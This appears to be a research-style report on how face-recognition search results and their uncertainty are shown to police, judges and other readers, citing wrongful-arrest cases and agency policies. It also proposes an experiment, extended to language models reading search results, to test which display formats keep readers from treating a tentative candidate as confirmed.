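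*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read language models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then reworded the explanations to sound unsure when the model's internal probability for its answer was low and sure when it was high. Readers' estimates moved closer to the true accuracy, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

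In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how 404 people answered medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), participants agreed with its answers less often and gave more correct answers, because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

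In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the expressions of doubt were informative because they varied with the model's confidence. The same warning on every page of results can only make readers more cautious about every list.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. An agency worried that admitting uncertainty will discredit its software therefore has some reason to express that uncertainty in numbers.

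Readers also disagree about what the words mean. A 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries read the UN climate panel's probability phrases. The panel uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%, but readers took such phrases to mean a chance closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the gap. In a 2013 study by Kristy Martire and colleagues, people sometimes even treated an expert's "weak" support for guilt as evidence of innocence.

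The case for frequencies comes mainly from problems in which people have to combine several figures. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled such experiments in 2017 and found that about 4% of people solved the problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given counts of cases, so about three-quarters still failed with counts. For the police force, the counts version would be "Of 1,000 searches, 345 had a high first score, and in 280 of those the first candidate was right." A reader can divide 280 by 345 to get 81%, without using Bayes' rule. Rewriting "40%" as "40 in 100" saves no calculation, so it probably helps much less.

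None of these experiments asked anyone to choose from a candidate list, and the studies that used actual lists tested simpler forms. Dror and colleagues varied the order of fingerprint candidates. Stewart and Kukucka used similarity percentages with lists of faces, as did Naser and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues showed a model's scores beside its ten best labels, but every image had a right label among the 1,000 available. Nobody seems to have tested calibrated probabilities with a "none of these" line, frequencies, or a statement of evidence on lists that might not contain the right answer, so the case for those three forms is inferred from other tasks.

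### Scales that separate tentative from confirmed

Some laboratories face the same problem every day and have agreed on how to grade their confidence in an answer. For example, chemists looking for unknown pollutants in river water may use high-resolution mass spectrometry, which measures the masses of molecules and their fragments very precisely. Software then proposes compounds that fit the measurements. In 2014, Emma Schymanski and colleagues proposed five levels of confidence for reporting the results.

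| Level | Name | What the chemist has |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed structure | A reference sample of the compound that behaves identically in the same instrument |
| 2 | Probable structure | A clear match with a library spectrum, or other evidence that leaves only one structure |
| 3 | Tentative candidates | Evidence for several possible structures, but not enough to choose between them |
| 4 | Molecular formula | The number of atoms of each element, but not their arrangement |
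| 5 | Exact mass | Only the mass |

The levels depend on the kind of evidence. A very good library match can raise a compound from tentative to probable, but however high the score, the chemist has to obtain the compound and measure it to confirm the match. Police could use similar levels, so that a face from a search would remain a tentative candidate at any similarity score until another kind of evidence linked that person to the crime.

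Hospital laboratories that identify bacteria often use bands of scores. Their instrument fires a laser at a sample, records a pattern of protein masses and compares it with a library. In a widely used version of Bruker's Biotyper system, the score runs from 0 to 3. At 2.3 or above, the species is highly probable. Between 2.0 and 2.3, the genus is secure and the species is probable, and between 1.7 and 2.0, only the genus is probable. Below 1.7, the system offers no reliable identification.

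These bands are easy to use, and they give a broader answer, or none, as the evidence weakens. But they can't make distinctions that the score misses. *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, is so closely related to *E. coli* that the standard method often cannot separate them, so a score in the top band for *E. coli* does not rule out *Shigella*, and the laboratory needs a different test to do that. The bands are also based on tests with known bacteria, so a police force could not use the cut-offs for a face program without doing similar work of its own.

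Police guidance contains parts of such a scale. The US digital-evidence group SWGDE recommends that face examiners describe the strength of a comparison on a standardized scale. That scale grades the resemblance between two pictures, so even its top grade would not show that someone committed a crime. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) has staff grade the information they receive with labels such as "confirmed", "probable", "doubtful" and "cannot be judged", and separately grade the reliability of its source. The policy does not state what evidence would turn a "probable" into a "confirmed". Such evidence requirements are the most useful part of the chemists' scale.

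No published experiment seems to have tested whether the labels in these scales keep non-specialists from treating a tentative candidate as confirmed. Chemists know what level 3 means because they use it, but a judge who reads "probable" in a warrant application may take it in the everyday sense.

### "Investigative lead only"

The most common safeguard on police search results is a statement that they are only a lead. Clare Garvie's 2023 guide for the NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, quotes the Michigan State Police version, which is printed in capitals at the top of each report and adds that the result "is not probable cause to arrest". The same agency ran the search that led to the arrest of Robert Williams. New York's police manual contains a similar rule, but Garvie describes detectives there who sent a shop worker a single picture of their "possible match", with a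 message asking whether this was the man who had often come into the store.

The Jacksonville Beach policy shows how an officer can follow such wording and still arrest the wrong person. It described results as leads and directed officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search, but it did not explain how to make that determination. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough, and Dillon's investigator arranged one.

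British guidance has failed in a similar way, according to *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by Gould, the solicitor suing the police for Choudhury. Gould writes that the College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, describes matches as "investigative leads only". By Gould's account, Thames Valley Police nevertheless had Choudhury arrested for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles from his home in Southampton. He had no convictions, and his picture was in the database only because of a wrongful arrest more than four years before the burglary. Police held him for almost ten hours, until the officers who came to interview him saw that he was not the man in the footage.

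A draft from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which the FBI founded, has more specific rules. Its required disclaimer, quoted in the psychologist Fitzgerald's *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026), again calls the result a lead and "not a positive identification". But the draft would also bar police from calling a lead an identification or corroborating it solely with an eyewitness. That would have ruled out both the wording and the method used against Dillon. The group accepted public comments on the draft until May 2026, and its standards bind a police force only if the force or a law adopts them.

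The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted 15 departments that made arrests without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies, which suggests that the gap between policy and practice is common. Some departments replied that officers can judge for themselves whether two pictures show the same person. An officer who believes this will count a second look at the pictures as corroboration and see no conflict with the policy. In St. Louis, where written policy called search results "nonscientific", the detective in Christopher Gatlin's case said, when questioned by a lawyer, that the steps that led to the arrest were not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

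These cases show that a warning is not enough, but they don't show that it has no effect, because nobody hears about cases where an officer read the warning and dropped a weak lead. An experiment could settle this by giving the same candidate list to two groups of officers, one with the warning and one without, but none seems to exist.

The content of the warning may matter too. "Investigative lead only" describes the result's legal status but gives no reason to doubt it. Detroit's version also explains that poor pictures cause more errors and that every result is false if the suspect has no photograph in the database. A force that knew how often its lists omit the person sought could include the figure: "In 55 of every 100 searches, nobody on the list is the person sought." Stating the odds might make people choose less often, as the stronger lineup warning did, but they might also make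 fewer correct identifications.

### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people and search government records for their faces. In January 2026, the 404 Media article *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reported that ICE had told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which is the opposite of warning users that a candidate may be the wrong person.

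The public source for this is Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that ICE officials called an apparent match definitive and said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. Thompson is a critic of the app, and he is recounting what officials told him, not quoting a written ICE policy. His account is good evidence that officials made the claim, but weaker evidence of what officers do.

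Court records from Oregon show that at least one officer was less certain. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, he photographed a woman during an arrest in October 2025, and the app returned only a "similar person". He "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and a second search returned someone else. The Daily Beast's *ICE agents bare surveillance tech use in deportation frenzy* quotes another officer's testimony, apparently about a different system: "You still do your checks." The available reports therefore do not establish that officers generally treated the app's results as definitive.

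If Thompson's account is accurate, however, no wording on the screen would help much. A label such as "similar person" leaves the person's identity open to other evidence, but an officer who is allowed to ignore a birth certificate has no need to look for any. Even a correct face match shows only who someone is, and the records that determine whether that person may stay in the country can be wrong or out of date.

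### Rules that require other evidence

Anyone reviewing a case can check whether the file contains the independent evidence that a rule requires, but nobody can check whether officers kept a warning in mind.

Detroit's rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), which ended Williams's lawsuit. They require "additional independent reliable evidence" for an arrest. A lineup cannot count as that evidence, and an officer's own comparison of the pictures should not either, since it only repeats the search. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* explains that Detroit police also may not hold a lineup based on a search result alone, so Detroit is at least as strict as Indiana.

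Indiana's law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars only lineups held without "other evidence" against the suspect, although the ACLU's complaint for Dillon describes the law as a ban on arrests. An officer who skipped the lineup and relied on the facial recognition search would not violate this law, but a judge might still refuse the warrant.

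Breaking the rules can have consequences in both places. In Indiana, a court may exclude the identification if police did not follow the procedures, according to Banks & Brower's *What Changes to Indiana Criminal Law were Made in 2025?* (2025), though police may use approved alternatives when the normal procedures are impracticable. In Detroit, an officer who breaks the face-search policy can be fired, and the federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

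Detroit also controls what the next reader sees. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead, and the report on it must accompany any warrant request that names the person. The report must include the original probe and any edits to it, note anything that makes the probe unreliable, such as shadow or a turned head, and state how many other pictures of the same person the database holds and when each was taken. That last requirement would have drawn attention to Williams's current licence photograph, which appeared on neither list. But the directive does not require the report to state whether the search returned those other pictures, or to list the other candidates and their scores. A judge in Detroit would learn far more about a lead than Dillon's judge did, but could still think that the search had produced only one name.

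How much these rules protect suspects depends on what counts as evidence. Suppose Reed has a 40% chance of being the thief, and police learn that he lives in the town where the bicycle disappeared. If 80% of guilty first candidates live there, but so do 70% of innocent ones because the gallery consists mostly of local mugshots, the probability rises only to 43%. If police instead find his fingerprint on the lock, and would find one for half of guilty candidates and one in a thousand innocent ones, the probability rises to 99.7%. (These figures are invented.) Indiana's phrase "other evidence" could cover either fact. Detroit's "independent reliable evidence" is better, but supervisors and judges still have to decide whether a fact distinguishes the suspect from other people the search might have returned.

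The evidence also has to link the candidate to the crime, not just to the picture. In July 2024, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau on suspicion of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check after a face search on a bank's security footage. He spent three days in jail. The search had correctly matched him to the man in the footage, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 check on the same day. The Washington Post reported his lawyer's view that the time of the transaction or his bank records would have revealed the mistake.

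## How to test whether a format prevents collapse

The experiment proposed below would compare the five forms from the bicycle example on lists that may not contain the right answer. Nobody has run it, and its figures are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Lists and formats

The researchers photograph several hundred volunteers twice, months apart, with good and bad cameras. They put one picture of each volunteer in a large gallery and use the other as the probe for a real face search that returns three candidates. They then remove that volunteer's picture and repeat the search to get a target-absent list for the same probe.

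Real searches matter because the faces that are hard for software tend to be hard for people too. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* criticises earlier experiments for assigning "same" and "different" labels to faces at random. Its own experiments used a real system that made no errors, so they could not show how people respond to wrong advice. Removing the volunteer from the gallery makes this testable, because even excellent software must then put the wrong person first.

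Each participant sees 20 lists in one of the five forms (names in order, similarity percentages, calibrated probabilities, frequencies, or evidence for each candidate). Half of the lists are sorted by score, and the other half are in random order and labelled as random. Each score stays with its face, so the researchers can tell whether people favour the first place or the high score. Stewart and Kukucka could not tell because their highest score always came first.

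The right person is on 20%, 45% or 70% of the lists, depending on the participant, and the labels have to match these rates. If the software ranks the right person first in eight out of nine lists that include them, the label for the highest-scoring candidate should show an 18%, 40% or 62% chance of being the right person.

There is good reason to vary the rate of mismatches. According to *You shall not pass*, people checking identity documents made more errors on whichever type of case was rarer, matches or mismatches. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 78 people compared pairs of faces with the help of advice from an AI system. Accuracy did not change significantly when the share of mismatches fell from 50% to 10% or 5%, but participants became more inclined to say "match". Each participant saw only four mismatched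 pairs at the 10% rate and two at the 5% rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a change in accuracy.

Each participant sees target-absent lists at the same rate throughout the test because earlier lists can affect later decisions. Boudry, Nador and Ramon (2024) found this effect with lists of three faces in *Determinants of Face Recognition*. However, participants could not answer "nobody" in the blocks without target-absent lists, so the effect of the rate cannot be separated from the effect of the missing option.

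Deciding whether to tell participants the rate is harder, so the researchers tell half of them and leave the other half to learn it from the format, if the format gives it. Mistakes in the informed half are evidence of poor reasoning. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's use of AI predictions, only ten met this standard. The uninformed half shows what effect each format would have in an ordinary office, where police reviewers usually don't know the rate.

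### What participants decide

For each list, participants say which candidate, if any, is the person sought. They also divide 100 percentage points among the three candidates and "nobody on this list". Choosing the right person counts as a correct identification, and choosing any other candidate counts as a false one, even if the right person is on the list.

Participants then pick an action for one candidate and earn or lose points.

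| Action | Candidate is right | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name the candidate without a check | +10 | −30 |
| Pay 3 points for a check, then name the candidate only if it confirms the match | +7 | −3 |
| Close the search | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the candidate is right, checking earns a participant 10*p* − 3 points on average, so it is better than closing the search when *p* is above 30%. Naming the candidate without checking is the best choice only when *p* is above 90%. A participant who mistakes a similarity score of 93% for a probability will therefore name the candidate without checking, and the researchers will see the misreading from that choice.

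### Scoring beliefs

The Brier rule scores the stated probabilities. The researchers square the difference between each possible answer's stated probability and its outcome (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), then add up the squares. Lower totals are better.

Take the police force whose first candidate is right in 40% of searches, another candidate in 5% and nobody in 55%. Someone who states exactly those probabilities loses 0.665 when the first candidate is right, 1.365 when another is, and 0.365 when nobody is. The expected loss is

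0.40 × 0.665 + 0.05 × 1.365 + 0.55 × 0.365 = 0.535.

Someone who is certain of the first candidate loses nothing in 40% of searches and 2 in the other 60%, an average of 1.2.

| First candidate | Another candidate | Nobody | Expected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 5% | 55% | 0.535 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.667 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.900 |
| 93% | 0% | 7% | 1.049 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.200 |

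A format that scared all users into being certain that no candidate was right would also score badly, even though "nobody" is the most common correct answer.

The Brier rule is a proper scoring rule, which *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) defines as one under which honest reporting gives the highest expected payoff. Participants may not see why, however. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson in which people reported more accurate beliefs when told that honesty would maximize their expected payment than when shown the payment formula. It also warns that paying for beliefs can distort other decisions. The researchers should therefore give the simple explanation rather than the formula, pay for one randomly chosen answer, and convert the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, because paying in proportion to the score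 assumes that participants don't mind risk.

### The best decision the display allows

Different formats give users different information, so researchers should compare each group's average loss with the lowest that its display allows. A reader who knows only the overall frequencies cannot average a loss below 0.535. If the display also shows whether the first score is high, the reader can give the first candidate a probability of 81% when it is and 18% when it isn't, which lowers the best average loss to 0.365. If users of that display average 0.50, they have done better than anyone could without the score, but have achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

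The same comparison works for actions. Participants who have only the overall frequencies do best by always checking the first candidate, which earns 1 point per search. Participants who have the score do best by checking only the high-scoring candidates, which earns 1.77 points. A participant who chooses to check a 40% candidate has decided well even if the candidate turns out to be wrong. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about a doctor who acts on the most likely diagnosis and then learns that the patient had a rarer illness.

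These benchmarks cover only the words and numbers. Participants also see faces, so a skilled examiner could beat the benchmarks. Two extra groups would help separate the sources of information. One sees the faces in random order without scores or labels, and the other sees the labels without faces.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to combine such results. For cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, it calculates how well someone could do by choosing correctly between them. Suppose the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, scores 1.0 point per search, and participants score 1.2. Ideal choices between the two answers would score 1.8, or 1.6 if they followed the AI exactly as often as participants did. Then half of the possible gain of 0.8 is lost because participants follow the AI in the wrong cases.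 Another quarter is lost because they follow it too often or too rarely, and a change in general trust could recover only this quarter.

Researchers can locate the mistake more precisely by asking about each of the errors that Hullman, Kale and Hartline distinguish: starting with the wrong background rate, misreading the display, failing to combine the two, and choosing a poor action despite sound beliefs. Someone who overlooked "nobody 55%" needs a clearer page, but a different remedy is needed if they read it, believed it and still named Reed.

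### Why accuracy alone misleads

The next table compares three hypothetical formats for three-candidate lists, where 45% of the lists include the right person. It uses the two-high-threshold model, which separates recognition from guessing, and assumes that users never detect that the right person is missing.

| Format | Recognition | Guessing | Correct identifications when present | Anyone chosen when absent | Overall accuracy |
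|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 0.45 | 0.40 | 52% | 40% | 57% |
| Warning | 0.45 | 0.20 | 49% | 20% | 66% |
| Better pictures | 0.60 | 0.40 | 65% | 40% | 62% |

The warning gives the highest accuracy, although it doesn't help anyone recognize a face. Only the better pictures help with recognition, and they give the second-highest accuracy. If 80% of the lists contained the right person, the warning's advantage over the plain format would shrink from 9 percentage points to 1.

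Reducing false identifications is still worthwhile, and an agency may reasonably want its reviewers to be more cautious. But it should know that added caution is what the new display provides, because a simple instruction might do the same more cheaply.

An ROC curve built from participants' stated probabilities separates caution from better discrimination without assuming a particular model of guessing. A format that only makes people more cautious moves them along the same curve, while one that improves discrimination raises the curve. The curve depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a group that adds 20 points to every probability could still have a perfect curve, though the error would worsen its Brier score.

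Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, defend this method against critics who object that it groups choices of fillers with rejections. They reply that police want to know how well witnesses separate guilty suspects from innocent ones, and nobody will charge a filler. That is a fair answer for lineups, but a search list has no fillers, so every choice from a target-absent list should count as false. With the settings from one of their simulations, the false choice rate for target-absent lineups of six photographs is 11% if only choices of the innocent suspect count, but 65% if every choice counts.

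Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, point out that one lineup procedure can be better than another by area under the curve but worse by estimates of underlying memory strength. The area is more useful for choosing a format, since an agency cares about the errors its reviewers make, whatever the cause.

The two-high-threshold model could also measure how strongly a format draws people to the highest-scoring candidate. One of its parameters accounts for choices of a lineup suspect who stands out from the fillers, and the highest-scoring candidate could be treated as the suspect. Suppose participants choose that candidate on 24% of target-absent lists and each of the other two on 8%. If guesses are spread evenly, 8 of the 24 points are guesses, and the other 16 arise because the candidate stands out. Some of that will be real resemblance, so researchers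 should compare formats on the same lists. Winter and colleagues validated the parameter with birthmarks, so using it with scores would require separate validation. The method would also fail if high scores made candidates stand out more on target-present lists than on target-absent ones, because the model assumes an equal effect on both.

Studies of AI advice support measuring discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, separately from caution. Berger and colleagues treat advice-taking as a detection task in which people try to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. When people in their data disagreed with the AI, they were only somewhat more likely to accept its answer when it was right than when it was wrong, which gives a discrimination score (*d*′) of about 0.43, where 0 means no discrimination. Participants could have matched the researchers' alternative method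 by accepting more advice when spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where the AI was far better than people. They would have needed much better discrimination to match it when judging book reviews, where people and AI were both good.

### The colleague who gets the report

For two of the lists, participants also write a short note to a colleague who must decide what to do next. A new participant reads the note without seeing the list, divides 100 points among the same possibilities, and chooses an action.

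The Brier rule shows how much doubt disappears at each step. Suppose the right probabilities are 40%, 5% and 55%, the writer believes 60%, 5% and 35%, and the reader ends up at 80%, 5% and 15%. The expected loss rises from 0.535 to 0.615 for the writer and 0.855 for the reader. A quarter of the added loss arose when the writer read the list. The rest arose when the writer passed the result on, so a study that questioned only the writers would have missed most of the collapse.

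Several people should read each note, since a single reader may be unusually trusting. Coders who do not know which format was used should record whether the note mentions the other candidates, the chance that none of them is right, and where the numbers come from. Another group of readers should get the note with the original list attached. If their beliefs are much more accurate, the agency should probably attach the list instead of training people to write better notes.

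Language models increasingly write such summaries, and Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, show a way to test them. They passed a 195-word news story through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling it each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The town's name survived in every chain. Hedges had a half-life of one retelling, and percentages lasted hardly longer. When the researchers asked the model to write the final message for a human reader, almost none of the lost details came back.

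The story was about library renovations, and its percentages were mostly side details from a survey. A model might preserve "nobody 55%" more reliably if that were the main finding. The chains also didn't always make claims sound more certain. In another of the researchers' studies, ten texts that ranged from very hesitant to extremely assertive all drifted towards moderate confidence. Such a chain could weaken "100% match" and strengthen "possibly Reed", so the test should measure readers' beliefs as well as count the surviving hedges.

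### How many people

Suppose participants choose someone from 40% of target-absent lists in the plain format, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. With one decision from each person, the usual two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² / 0.10² ≈ 356.

The 0.35 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the 5% error rate, and 0.84 sets the 80% power. Because the experiment compares four formats with the plain one, a strict correction for four tests raises the required sample size to about 506 per group.

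Having each person judge several lists reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who guesses on one list is likely to guess on the next. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the researchers need 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many decisions as they would if the decisions were independent. With eleven target-absent lists per person and a ρ of 0.2, they need three times as many decisions, which takes about 138 people per format.

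This sample could still miss a serious loss of correct identifications. Suppose people find the right person on 60% of target-present lists in both formats, and the researchers want to rule out a loss of more than 5 percentage points. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, they need about 1,190 decisions per format if each comes from a different person. With nine such lists each and the same ρ, they need about 343 people per format, or 1,715 altogether, so this requirement determines the size of the study.

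The number of different faces matters too. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, the estimated variance in difficulty between face pairs was about four times the variance between participants. An experiment with thousands of people but only ten lists could produce a precise result that doesn't apply to other lists, because those ten might be unusual. The analysis should treat both people and lists as samples from larger groups, as Kokje and colleagues did.

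### Experience, habit and time

A format that helps the public may be useless to trained examiners, or the reverse. Only a few dozen examiners may be available, so each would have to use several formats on different lists. An examiner who has seen "nobody 55%" will remember it when the next format leaves it out. The researchers should therefore tell all examiners the rate at the start. With examiners, the experiment can then test only how each format presents the information.

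A 20-minute experiment will probably overstate a warning's effect. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds after three exposures. Some participants should return daily for a week or two so that researchers can compare their first and last sessions. A line of text that changes from list to list may hold attention longer than a fixed notice, but this also needs testing.

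The researchers should record how long users spend on each list. If a format takes 30 seconds longer and lowers false choices from 40% to 30%, the hypothetical police force would spend about eight extra hours on 1,000 searches and avoid 55 false identifications. About nine minutes for each one avoided is little time if a false identification could lead to an arrest.

### Fixing the rules beforehand

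The experiment measures many outcomes, so some format will look good on one of them by chance. The researchers should publish their plan before collecting data, naming false identifications on target-absent lists as the main outcome and setting a 5-point loss of correct identifications as the limit. Kokje and colleagues published such plans and later changed their analysis for the first experiment. Because the original plan was public, they could report the change openly and readers could judge it.

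The researchers also have to state in the plan whom they will exclude. Kokje and colleagues dropped participants who were right less than half the time, which is sensible when half of the face pairs match. In this experiment, someone who always named the highest-scoring candidate would be right on 40% of the lists at the middle rate, so the same rule would remove the people whose behaviour the study is about. It would be better to test whether people understand the instructions before assigning them to a format, and then keep everyone who is assigned.

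### Language models as readers

The same design works for a language model that reads search results, with pages in place of faces. The researchers write pages about invented people, places and events so the model cannot answer from memory. Some questions are about two people with the same name, and others are about a date that the pages disagree about.

For each question, the researchers save one set of results and make several versions of it. One has the pages in a different order. Another omits every page with the right answer but keeps the pages about the namesake or the wrong date. They also vary the format, for example by adding relevance scores or a line giving the chance that no page has the answer. They keep everything else the same, as in the replays by Selvam and Ghosh.

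The outcomes measured are the same as for people. Coders record whether the model gives one answer, mentions the alternative, or reports that the results are inconclusive. The model also assigns a probability to each answer and to "none", which the researchers score with the Brier rule. This is done in separate runs because asking for probabilities may itself make the model's answers more cautious. Human participants then read the answers from the runs without probabilities and state their own beliefs, because a hedge does little good if readers overlook it.

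Researchers should generate each answer several times. Selvam and Ghosh estimated that random variation between answers caused 45% of the variance in the effects they measured from single answers. Five answers per version would reduce the total variance to 64% of the original (0.55 + 0.45/5). Even unlimited repetition could not reduce it below 55%, so after five answers, adding questions is better. Their 89 independent groups of questions gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 8.5 percentage points. Detecting an effect half that size would take roughly four times as many groups.

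A thousand answers from one model also can't stand in for answers from a thousand readers, because they only show how that version behaves with those instructions. The company may replace that version within months. The researchers should test several models and keep the saved results so that they can repeat the test on new models.

Another drawback of saved results is that the model cannot search again when it finds a conflict, whereas a good answer engine might do so and find the missing page. An additional test could let the model search freely within a closed collection of the invented pages. For some questions, the collection would not contain the right answer, and the researchers could see whether the model reports that it found nothing or answers with the namesake.
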